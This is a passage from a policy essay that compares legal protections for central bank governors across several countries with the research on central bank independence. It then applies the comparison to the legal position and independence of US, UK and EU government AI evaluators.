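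### Whether the law kept the pressure mild

A sceptic can say that Brazil's law passed no real test, because Lula might have left the governor in place without it. He complained but took no step towards dismissal. He didn't even use the lawful means he had, since the National Monetary Council kept the inflation target unchanged in February 2023 despite his criticism. During his earlier presidency, from 2003 to 2010, he could have dismissed his governor, Henrique Meirelles, at any time, but Meirelles served all eight years and kept rates high for much of that period.

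But Lula had chosen Meirelles himself, whereas Campos Neto was his opponent's choice. Under the old rules, Lula would have replaced Campos Neto in January 2023 without having to attack anyone. The law is the simplest explanation for why Campos Neto was still in office two years later. Lula acknowledged in March 2023 that it left dismissal to the Senate, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). The fixed end date also made it easier for Lula to wait. By July 2024, Campos Neto's term had less than six months left, and MercoPress' *Brazil* (2024) described Lula as waiting for it to end.

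The legal ground for dismissal also fit Lula's complaint poorly. Inflation had exceeded the upper limit of the target range in both 2021 and 2022, so he could have called Campos Neto's failure recurrent. But that would have meant accusing the governor of keeping rates too low for too long, when Lula's complaint was that they were too high. Because the law tied dismissal to the bank's own objectives, it was awkward to remove a governor for being too strict, even apart from the need for Senate approval.

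Markets also restrained Lula, though not consistently. In early February 2023 his criticism pushed up the interest rates that traders expected, the opposite of what he wanted. Two weeks later he said he was "not interested in fighting" Campos Neto, but he resumed his attacks in March.

The sceptic is probably right that Lula never wanted Campos Neto removed badly enough to fight hard for it. But the law meant that removing him would take a public fight for 41 Senate votes, where previously there was no obstacle, and a moderate obstacle can be enough to deter a moderately determined president. We don't know whether it would deter someone as determined as Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Such a president would at least have to persuade the Senate or openly defy it, whereas Erdoğan needed only his own signature. Galípolo's term runs until the end of 2028, halfway through the presidential term that begins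 in January 2027.

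## What the cases share, and what data from many countries show

The table compares the attacks on central bankers in six countries. The last three columns show how each official fared on the three tests of whether protection survived.

| Case | Legal protection | Route of attack | Who could block it | Kept the post? | Decided independently? | Outsiders' belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey's governors, 2019–24 | Two narrow grounds for removal | Presidential decree | Courts, years later | No | Mostly no; untested since 2023 | Badly damaged |
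| Martin, US, 1965 | For-cause | Private threats | Courts, untested | Yes | Yes, though less so later | Unclear |
| Burns, US, 1971–72 | For-cause | Friendly appointee, private pressure, leaks | Few people knew enough to try | Yes | Probably not | Weakened over several years |
| Volcker, US, 1984 | For-cause | Private order | Nobody else knew | Yes | Untested | Unaffected |
| Powell, US, 2025–26 | For-cause | Threats, criminal investigation | Judges and senators | Yes | Probably | Mostly intact |
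| Cook, US, since 2025 | For-cause | Accusation of fraud | Judges | Yes, so far | Yes | Mostly intact |
| Sanusi, Nigeria, 2014 | Two thirds of the Senate must agree | Suspension | Courts, too late | No | Yes, until suspended | Audit supported his revised figure |
| Redrado, Argentina, 2010 | A commission of Congress must advise | Emergency decrees | Judges and Congress | No | Yes, but his successor complied | Unclear |
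| Rimšēvičs, Latvia, 2018 | Serious misconduct only, with appeal to an EU court | Ban from work during an investigation | The EU court | Returned after a year | Untested | Damaged by the bribery case |
| Campos Neto, Brazil, 2023–24 | 41 senators must agree | Public criticism | The Senate | Yes | Mostly | Briefly shaken |

Strict legal wording did not decide who stayed in office, as Turkey and the United States show. Executives who wanted to remove an official were more likely to fail when someone outside the executive branch could stop the removal quickly, or when they expected someone to do so. Speed was not enough in Argentina, where a judge acted within a day but a congressional commission later backed the president.

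Several executives avoided the legal procedure for removing a central bank governor. Goodluck Jonathan suspended his governor, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner exempted herself by decree, and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan relied on rules about other officials. Their avoidance suggests that the procedure was a real constraint. But it was easy to avoid, because the statutes covered dismissal in detail and had few provisions against other ways to keep a governor from working.

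Giving in did not reliably protect a central banker's job either. Arthur Burns probably gave in to Richard Nixon and stayed, but Murat Uysal cut rates as Erdoğan wanted and lost his post. Roberto Campos Neto mostly resisted and finished his term.

These cases cannot show how much the law itself contributed, because the countries where the law held also had stronger courts and legislatures. The cases are also limited to conflicts that someone noticed. Studies of many countries include quiet periods too, and some follow the same country as its law or politics changes.

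### Legal independence and inflation

The index of legal independence by Cukierman and colleagues scores 16 provisions of a central bank's statute from 0 to 1. On the dismissal provision, a law that allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy scores 0.83, and one that lets the executive dismiss the governor unconditionally scores 0. Dismissal has little weight in the index, so a country that abolished for-cause protection would lower its total score by only about 0.04.

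They compared these scores with inflation from 1950 to 1989, using one observation per country per decade. To keep a few extreme inflations from dominating the results, they measured the share of its value that money loses in a year, which is inflation divided by one plus inflation. At 100% inflation, for example, money loses half its value.

Industrial countries whose central banks had more legal independence tended to have lower inflation. A rise in the legal independence score from Norway's 0.17 to West Germany's 0.69 was associated with an estimated fall in inflation from 8% to about 4.5%. Developing countries showed no such relationship. The laws were about equally protective in the two groups, with median scores of 0.33 and 0.34, so the difference probably came from how far governments obeyed them.

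The result for industrial countries came from the limits on lending to the government. The rules on appointing and dismissing governors, on who makes policy, and on what the bank should aim for added nothing significant. This classic evidence that central bank laws reduce inflation therefore hardly supports for-cause protection, but it isn't evidence against it either, because governors in industrial countries seldom left early under any law.

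A more recent study, Jung, Romelli and Farvaque's *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline*, covered 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 and found that legal reforms increasing independence improved monetary discipline and credibility. Such reforms reduce inflation most in democracies, in countries with flexible exchange rates, and in those without formal monetary policy targets, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026). The last finding makes sense if a public target already provides some of the discipline that a legal reform would add.

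Not everyone accepts that the laws matter. The Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* presents a study that calls the statistical case flawed and finds that legal independence does little to predict price stability. The choice of index may explain some of the disagreement. *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, a survey of the research by Eijffinger and de Haan (2026), points out that most indices derive from the one by Cukierman and colleagues, yet give some central banks very different scores.

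The 1992 index leaves out the features that mattered most in the individual cases: whether a governor can go to court, how fast a court can act, and whether the executive can suspend a governor instead of dismissing one. On dismissal, Turkey's Article 28 and the Federal Reserve Act would both score 0.83. A study that uses such an index could find that the law has no effect on dismissals even if a quick court order has a large one.

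### What the turnover rate shows

The governor turnover rate is the average number of changes of governor per year. Cukierman and colleagues suggest that independence suffers seriously when the rate exceeds a threshold between 0.2 and 0.25, because governors then tend to leave office before the politicians who choose them.

Five governors left Turkey's central bank in the 7.8 years from April 2016, when Murat Çetinkaya took office, to February 2024, a rate of 0.64 a year. If every governor had served a full four-year term, the rate would have been 0.25. The result depends on which departures and years one counts.

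| Departures counted | Period | Number | Years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | July 2019 to February 2024 | 5 | 4.6 | 1.09 |
| All | April 2016 to February 2024 | 5 | 7.8 | 0.64 |
| All | April 2016 to December 2026 | 5 | 10.6 | 0.47 |
| Dismissals | April 2016 to February 2024 | 3 | 7.8 | 0.38 |
| Dismissals for keeping rates too high | April 2016 to February 2024 | 2 | 7.8 | 0.26 |

The highest figure is inflated because its period begins with a departure and leaves out the three years Çetinkaya had already served. The lowest is barely above the benchmark of 0.25, even though it includes the two clearest attacks on the bank's independence.

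Across developing countries, Cukierman and colleagues found that higher turnover of central bank governors went with much higher inflation. They estimated that a rise from 0.25 to 0.64 changes a year would go with a rise in inflation from 10% to 25%. Frequent changes seemed to matter more than broken terms, since the ratio of governors' actual terms to their legal terms explained nothing further once turnover was included. The legal length of the term explained only about 7% of the variation in turnover.

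The turnover rate would miss most of the American conflicts. Burns served for eight years, so his period looks stable. Lisa Cook does not lead the Fed, so her dismissal would not count. Lamido Sanusi's suspension in Nigeria would also barely change the rate, raising it from 0.20 to 0.21, because it came a little over three months before the end of his five-year term.

Inflation can also cause turnover, since a government may sack a governor over rising prices. Cukierman and colleagues found that more turnover in one decade predicted higher inflation in the next, and that higher inflation predicted more turnover, a pattern they called a "vicious circle". They tried to isolate the effect of turnover by predicting it partly from turnover and inflation in the previous decade, and the link with inflation remained strong. This only partly solves the problem, because a country with unstable politics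 for twenty years may have high turnover and high inflation in both decades without either causing the other.

Dreher, de Haan and Sturm (2007), in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?*, examined 137 countries from 1970 to 2004. Governors were more likely to lose their posts when inflation was high, when politics was unstable, around elections, and near the end of their terms. In the version published a year later, they found that turnover no longer had a significant link with inflation once they allowed for inflation's effect on turnover. They concluded that the turnover rate is a poor indicator of independence. Their result is probably the safer one because they used twice as many countries and more recent data.

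Dreher, Sturm and de Haan returned to the subject in *When is a central bank governor replaced?* (2010), this time looking only at governors who left before their legal terms ended. They used a model that compares years within the same country, and reran it with many combinations of other variables to see which results held up. Political instability again made early replacement more likely, as did having served a larger share of the term. The second result suggests that governors are most at risk of early removal near the end of their terms. An executive gains less time by removing a governor that late, but a court also has less time to reinstate the governor.

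### Pressure without dismissal

Binder measured pressure directly, using reports on 118 central banks from two firms that analyse political and economic risk. The analysts described pressure on just over 5% of the banks in an average quarter, and on 14% in early 2019. The average share over a whole year was about 10%, according to the published version of Binder's paper.

Overall, central banks with stronger legal independence came under political pressure as often as others, though slightly less often in lower-income countries. Pressure was less common in democracies and in countries with more checks and balances. Pressure, unlike legal independence, was associated with higher and more persistent inflation. Binder concludes that legal independence does not seem to protect central banks from interference.

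That conclusion goes further than the data, which show only that a protective law does not stop politicians from applying pressure. The law may still help a bank withstand it. A president who can replace a governor at will has no need to complain in public, but one who cannot may have few other options. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva attacked Campos Neto loudly in part because he could not easily remove him. If this happens often, effective protection could increase the pressure that analysts report.

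When a central bank gains legal independence, politicians can no longer give its governor orders, so they may also take more care to appoint someone who will do what they want without being told. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) cites a 2022 finding by Ioannidou and colleagues that reforms giving central banks more operational independence were associated with more politically motivated appointments.

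Populist governments seem to prefer changing the law to dismissing the governor. In *Populism and central bank independence*, Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan followed about 60 countries from 1996 to 2018. When the rhetoric of a country's parties became more populist, legal independence fell by 4.6 percentage points on Romelli's index and 11.7 on Ana Carolina Garriga's. Populist governments were no more likely than others to replace a governor early. The paper suggests that dismissal is "costly and visible", and may be unnecessary if pressure is enough to change policy.

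The data end in 2018, just before Çetinkaya's dismissal and years before Donald Trump tried to remove Cook, so they may cover a period when populists were more cautious than they are now. The gap between 4.6 and 11.7 points also shows how much an estimate can depend on the index. Still, if statutes had no effect, politicians would have little reason to use votes and time to weaken them.

Governments strengthen central bank independence laws more often than they weaken them. Romelli counts 35 reforms after 2016 that increased legal independence and 7 that reduced it, according to IMFS (2026), a research institute in Frankfurt. Garriga stresses the many reversals of the past two decades. The count doesn't show whether these laws restrain governments, because a government might leave a law in place because repealing it would be too damaging or because, as in Turkey, it can ignore the law.

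### Politically motivated changes of governor

The main weakness of the turnover rate is that it treats a retirement and a purge alike. To avoid this, Bolhuis and colleagues examined all 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024. They classed a change as routine if it followed the normal rules and the press reported no sign of political displeasure or favour. For the rest, all three authors read the coverage and set aside departures over personal scandals, such as Hafize Gaye Erkan's in Turkey in 2024.

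| | Changes of governor | Politically motivated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 39 | 5 | 13% |
| Emerging markets | 93 | 45 | 48% |
| All | 132 | 50 | 38% |

Political changes of governor were concentrated in a few places. In four emerging markets they made up at least three quarters of all changes, while eleven of the 28 central banks had none. Governors who left in a political change had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for the others. People in countries where such changes were usual expected long-run inflation more than two percentage points above the official target.

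The share of changes of governor that were politically motivated had almost no relationship with legal independence on Romelli's index. This is some evidence against the idea that statutes protect governors, but the category includes changes that hardly any statute forbids, such as when a president waits for a term to end and then appoints an ally. A law could therefore prevent every unlawful dismissal and still leave the number of politically motivated changes high.

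The study also measured how strongly forecasters expected different governors to react to inflation. When forecasters' expected inflation rose by one percentage point, the interest rate they expected was 0.73 points higher under a routine appointee and 0.49 points higher under a political one. An expectation that the central bank will respond to inflation is close to what independence is supposed to produce.

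Bolhuis and colleagues estimated the effects of political changes of governor by comparing countries that had just announced one with countries where no governor was changing. They adjusted for recent inflation, growth, exchange rates and interest rates, and excluded countries that were at war, had pegged currencies or were receiving short-term IMF loans. After a political change, short-term interest rates fell and inflation rose over the following two years. Economic growth also rose.

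The extra growth differs from Drechsel's estimates for the United States, where pressure raised prices but had little effect on GDP. Changing the governor may instead work like the broken promise in Barro and Gordon's model, which brings a gain as long as it surprises people. If so, a president facing an election has a stronger motive to replace a governor than Drechsel's results suggest. But the estimates are imprecise, and a government that installs a friendly governor may also spend more, which could raise both growth and inflation.

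Long-term inflation expectations depended on who took over. They rose by half a point to one point over two years when the new governor held unorthodox views, such as a willingness to help finance the government. They did not change when the successor was orthodox, as in 32 of the 50 political changes. Investors seem to forgive political interference if they trust the person it puts in charge, as they did when Erdoğan replaced Uysal with Naci Ağbal.

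### Whether the law has an effect of its own

This evidence could mean that the law only reflects a political balance that would protect the bank anyway. On this reading, legislators write protective statutes and presidents leave governors alone because courts, parties and voters support an independent central bank, and a statute has no effect if nobody would defend the bank. Unassuming Economist's *Central bank independence* quotes Rogoff, who wrote in 2019 that "the letter of the law has little meaning if political support is lacking".

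Turkey's history supports this view. Article 28 protected the three governors before Çetinkaya, who each served a full five-year term. The same article, unchanged, did not protect him after Erdoğan had become more powerful. The law still played some part, because the change to a presidential system gave Erdoğan sole control over appointing governors, and therefore over dismissing them.

The American rulings of June 2026 support the same conclusion. On the same day, the Supreme Court upheld for-cause protection at the Fed and struck it down at the Federal Trade Commission. That difference can be explained by the justices' view of central banking but not by the wording of the statutes. Still, Cook would have had no case without the words "for cause" in the Fed's statute.

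Alternatively, the law may have its own effect by making an attack slow, visible and open to challenge. Brazil is the best test among the cases because its law changed shortly before a president inherited a governor appointed by his opponent. Lula's possible opponents in the Senate would have been there without the autonomy law, but they would have had no vote on dismissing Campos Neto.

This suggests that the two readings are partly compatible. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for a person or body that must agree before a change can be made. Keefer and Stasavage argued in *The limits of delegation* (2003) that delegating monetary policy to a central bank does more for credibility where there are several veto players. They reasoned that a government can easily overrule the bank if one party controls every step, but that the bank's decision is likely to stand if the government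 needs the consent of someone who prefers that decision.

Their evidence from many countries supported this. Where there were several political veto players, delegation improved credibility more and governments were less likely to replace governors for political reasons. Both effects were larger where the veto players disagreed more with each other. Binder's finding that checks and balances are associated with less pressure on central banks is consistent with these results. But the countries in such comparisons also differ in many other ways, and counting veto players can mislead when they agree with each other. Argentina's charter gave a congressional commission a say, but the commission agreed with the president.

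The statute therefore matters most where a president has real opponents who would otherwise have no say. Acemoglu, Johnson, Querubín and colleagues similarly argued in *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008) that central bank reforms should achieve little where constraints on politicians are very weak, because politicians will ignore the new law, or where constraints are already strong, because policy is already reasonable. They found that inflation fell most in countries between these extremes.

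They also found signs of a "seesaw effect", in which government spending tended to rise where reform reduced inflation, as if politicians had found another way to get what they wanted. Executives in the cases similarly turned to other methods of attack when the law blocked one. A president who cannot dismiss a governor over interest rates may threaten prosecution, search for misconduct or wait for vacancies. A study that measures only the method the law blocks will therefore overstate the law's effect.

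### Which way the causes run

Countries with protective laws could have lower inflation even if the laws have no effect. A public that remembers ruinous inflation may demand both a strong law and low inflation, and would punish politicians who interfered with the central bank even without the law. Romelli found that elections, inflation, earlier reforms and pressure from neighbouring countries affect how much legal independence a central bank has. Researchers can reduce this problem by following each country over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences in national attitudes. They cannot remove it entirely, because a government that has just decided to fight inflation may reform the central bank and cut the budget deficit in the same year.

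The bias can also work in the opposite direction, making useful laws look useless. Countries whose politicians often interfere have the most reason to pass protective statutes. If those statutes reduce interference from a very high level to a fairly high one, a comparison across countries will show strong laws alongside a lot of interference. This could partly explain why Binder, as well as Bolhuis and colleagues, found so little relationship between legal independence and interference.

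Eijffinger and de Haan call legal independence necessary but not sufficient for actual independence. The evidence that it is not sufficient is overwhelming, but "necessary" is too strong. The Fed gained its freedom from the Treasury in 1951 without any change in the law, and Henrique Meirelles kept Brazilian interest rates high for much of his eight years with no protection from dismissal. But both had presidents who were willing to tolerate their independence, and legal protection matters most under presidents who aren't.

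Research on other agencies gives another reason for caution. Gilardi (2007) found that veto players and uncertainty about re-election each shift governments' willingness to delegate power in one direction for central banks and in the other for regulatory agencies. Politicians evidently have different reasons for creating the two, and may have different reasons for respecting them.

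## The legal position of government AI evaluators

Lisa Cook and Turkey's governors had laws that limited their dismissal, but the heads of the American and British AI evaluators have no such law. The European Union does have a statute, which since August 2026 has let the EU's executive, the European Commission, take a dangerous model off the European market. But the EU's evaluator, the AI Office, is a department of the Commission.

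| | US: Center for AI Standards and Innovation | UK: AI Security Institute | EU: AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive decision | Executive decision | AI Act of 2024 and a Commission decision |
| Who chooses and can remove the head | The Commerce Department and, in practice, the White House | The science and technology department | The Commission |
| Yearly funding | $10 million from Congress, plus a loan | Roughly $80–90 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
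| Testing | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory if the Commission demands it |
| Who controls publication | The executive | The department | The Commission |
| Can a finding halt a model? | No | No | Only if the Commission acts on it |

### What the law gives each evaluator

The Biden administration created the American evaluator as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the Commerce Department's *AI Safety Institute*. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. FedScoop points out that Congress has not formally authorised CAISI. Its duties appear on a web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which the department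 could rewrite without asking Congress. The page describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer hands it over. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST (2026), which lets the testers see what a model can do. A company that disliked the findings could stop supplying them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that no federal agency or developer has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

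The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, now decides which models cross the government's threshold to be a "covered frontier model". President Donald Trump assigned this role in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which he signed in June 2026. The order tells several agencies to first develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. It lists the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, among the officials to consult, and it does not mention CAISI. The NSA director has no protection from dismissal either. Trump removed Timothy Haugh from the post in April 2025, little more than a year after Haugh took it up.

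The order explicitly imposes no mandatory licence or permit on models that cross this threshold. Developers may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House decided not to publish its framework for vetting models. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials have wrongly cleared a model if they don't know the standard, whereas anyone can compare inflation with a central bank's target.

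Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no act of Parliament established it. Civil-service employment rules give its staff some protection, but ministers can change its task or close it on their own authority. In February 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

The British institute still seems to have more influence than CAISI. Transformer reports that it has more than three times CAISI's staff, feeds its work into other regulators' decisions, and partners with the National Cyber Security Centre. The safety documents that the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic published for their 2026 models listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Part of the institute's influence comes from its closeness to the government. Its chief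 technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. That closeness would also make it easier for a prime minister to ask for a different finding.

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission sole power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, the kind that can perform many different tasks. Developers have had to follow these rules since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it from the EU market, though the developer could still sell it elsewhere. The Commission can fine a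 developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A scientific panel advises the AI Office. The AI Act forbids its members to take instructions from anyone, and lets the panel send a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then use its powers but doesn't have to. The Commission also selects the panel's members for renewable two-year terms, so a member who wants another term has some reason to avoid displeasing it.

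The EU treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from national governments. A French president who wanted the Commission to clear a French developer's model could lobby it but not dismiss anyone there. The AI Office has no similar protection from the Commission, which also promotes European industry and negotiates trade deals with the United States. A commissioner pursuing those goals can decide what happens after an unwelcome finding.

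### What has happened to the American evaluator

CAISI lost two directors in just over three months in 2026. Central bank governors used to stay in office longer than that even in Argentina, where turnover was high. But neither departure was clearly a punishment for a finding, and the accounts of both mix confirmed events with anonymous reports.

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the top job at CAISI in April, four days after he started. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department's account, reported by the Daily Signal, is that it chose someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic,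 though there are also good reasons to worry about an evaluator whose head has just left a company it tests. On either account, Burns had not yet had time to report on any model. His removal shows that the administration did not need to state a cause, hold a hearing or win a vote.

His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the department confirmed it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In a letter to Lutnick, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) wrote that press reports indicated the White House had ousted Fall as well, but nobody has shown that publicly. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became CAISI's acting head, and it still had no permanent head in early November.

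The evidence on withheld reports is also mixed. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo relayed the story in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, took the story seriously enough to ask the White House to let CAISI publish. In his letter, Budd (2026) argues that published findings help American researchers and have exposed security flaws in Chinese models.

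CAISI has published some research since the reported order, although ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, says that it has stopped. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model and dates from July. Khanna cites a preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, which CAISI and the British institute released the same month. CAISI still issues draft guidance, and NIST is taking comments on one document until February 2027.

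Khanna makes a narrower complaint, that CAISI no longer publishes what it finds about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although it was supposed to publish such work where appropriate under the administration's own AI plan. If the White House did order a pause, it evidently allowed exceptions. Both July assessments concern foreign competitors, so publishing them did not test CAISI's independence as publishing an unwelcome finding about a leading American model would.

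The administration did stop two American models that June, apparently without relying much on its evaluator. U.S. Senate (2026), a letter from five Democratic senators, describes the episode. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department cited a secret security concern, which officials later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The department lifted the controls 18 days later, after private negotiations.

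CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the order, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities. But Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence. It attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential aides, cabinet members and business leaders. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then pushed the Commerce Department to help reopen access.

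An executive can therefore halt a national developer on thin public evidence, or clear one despite the evidence against it. The risk of being halted gives developers their own reason to want an independent evaluator. The senators asked the administration what notice a company would get, whether it could submit technical evidence, and how it could appeal. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

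Two more changes followed in the autumn. On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of an era of "super intelligence". CAISI's latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, probably comes from that order and is not evidence about its independence. The second change may matter more. Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the White House or the department had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre and instead pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force.

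Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that closer contact with the president might bring the centre more prominence and money, and both could happen. There is no public evidence that anyone in the White House has changed a finding, but few outsiders would know if someone had.

### Could Congress protect an evaluator that can halt a model?

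Suppose Congress gave CAISI's director a fixed term, for-cause protection and the power to block a model's release. Under *Trump v. Slaughter*, the protection would fail if blocking a model counts as executive power. It is very hard to argue that forbidding a company to release its product, and penalising it if it does, is not executive power. The trade commissioners who lost their protection in *Slaughter* had a similar power, since they could order companies to stop unlawful practices. A court that followed the ruling would probably strike down the director's protection but leave the power to block models in place, so the president could replace the person who held that power.

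The director's lawyers would have to look for an exception like the Fed's, which rests on the early national banks. Their best precedent may be a steamboat law that Congress passed in 1838 after a series of deadly boiler explosions. It kept safety inspection at some distance from the president by having federal judges appoint the inspectors who certified hulls and boilers. The Supreme Court would probably want a stronger precedent, because this law came half a century after the Constitution and in 1852 Congress had the president appoint a new tier of supervising inspectors.

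An evaluator that only tested models and reported the results would have a much better case for protection from removal by the president. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that officials appointed by Congress could not enforce election law but could gather and publish information, as a congressional committee might. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, already has strong protection on this basis, with a 15-year term that the president cannot end. Congress could set up a model-testing body in the same way.

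Such a body would still depend on others for access. Developers who took part voluntarily could withdraw, and if the law compelled them to take part, the Justice Department would normally have to enforce it against a company that refused.

Congress might try to give an advisory report automatic consequences, for instance by suspending any model that the evaluator placed above the threshold. It tried something similar with the budget in 1985, when it passed a law requiring the head of the Government Accountability Office to calculate spending cuts that the president then had to carry out. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court struck this down because an official whom Congress could remove was in effect executing the law. An AI evaluator whom the president could remove only for cause would be in a slightly different position, but after *Slaughter* the objection would be much the same,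 because a report that binds the government or a company is more than advice.

An American evaluator can therefore probably have either protection from the president or the power to halt a model, but not both. Without that protection, its head could not expect a court order like the one that kept Cook in office.

Protecting lower-ranking officials is a partial solution. *Slaughter* concerns senior officials, and many government experts still have civil-service protection. Congress could protect the scientists who run the tests and leave the decision to halt with a political appointee. But the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), which concerned patent office judges, suggests that an appointee must be able to review what protected subordinates decide, so a superior could still overrule the scientists even if they kept their jobs. If the law also required publication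 of their original finding, the superior would at least have to overrule them publicly.

A developer could also commit to pausing its model depending on what the evaluator finds. The company would then stop the model itself, and the evaluator would exercise no government power over the company. This arrangement lasts only as long as the company keeps its commitment, and a president who wants the model released could press the company to abandon it.

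The federal rules on presidential dismissals don't apply to state agencies, so a state could pass a law creating an evaluator with the power to restrict models sold there and a head protected from dismissal, if the state's constitution allowed it. Congress could override such a law.

This conflict between power and protection is specific to the United States. The British Parliament can give a regulator any powers and protection by an ordinary act, though the next Parliament can repeal that act. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that legislators could let an independent agency ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) because the law clearly limited the agency's discretion. An AI agency with a tightly defined power to suspend models might pass the same test.

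### Proposals for a more independent evaluator

The American bills of 2026 would mainly establish CAISI in law and give it more money. The House science committee considered one of them, the AI Security and Innovation Act, in June. The draft bill (House Science Committee, 2026) lists the director's duties, including a process for voluntary agreements with developers. Transformer argues that writing CAISI's role into law would help protect it from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish.

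The bill would be an improvement, because closing CAISI would then take an act of Congress. It would do little to protect a director under pressure over one finding. It would also raise CAISI's funding to only $20 million, the most that House procedure allowed. CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, a third of it lent by a federal technology fund that the executive branch manages.

The bill also calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, since the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. A move might reduce that conflict, but the president can dismiss the head of any of those departments.

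The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. According to a U.S. House summary, the commerce secretary would appoint the director. Under American law, whoever appoints an official can normally also dismiss them, unless the statute provides otherwise.

The same draft would require developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to hire an "independent verification organization", a private auditor licensed by CAISI, to check their compliance with the act's transparency rules, Cybersecurity Dive reported. If the auditor found a potential hazard, the developer would have to report it or pay $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. For the smallest company covered, each fine would be 0.2% of a year's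 revenue, while the maximum fine under the EU's act is at least 3%. Developers would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations.

A president cannot fire private auditors, which is a clear advantage. But CAISI would license them, so an administration that controlled CAISI could threaten to withdraw their licences. Auditors would also have a reason to be lenient, because they would want to keep the developers as clients. Assigning auditors to companies at random, or paying them from a common fund, would weaken that motive.

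Giving private auditors the power to halt a model would raise the constitutional difficulty again. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run a federal telephone subsidy because a government agency still made the final decisions. An auditor's order to halt a model would probably need similar supervision, and the president could dismiss the official supervising it.

NetChoice, a technology trade group, objects to the audits for other reasons, saying they could put trade secrets and private records at risk. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal scholar Charlie Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so many state AI laws. If it also prevented states from creating their own evaluators, it would remove the only way to create an evaluator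 with both power and protection in the United States.

Not all proposals that model AI oversight on finance copy the protected tenure of central bankers. In 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board. They modeled it on the Financial Stability Board, through which central banks, finance ministries and regulators coordinate their work. The Financial Stability Board cannot bind its members. A similar body for AI could compare national findings and make a suspicious clearance easier to spot, but it could not protect an evaluator from its own government.

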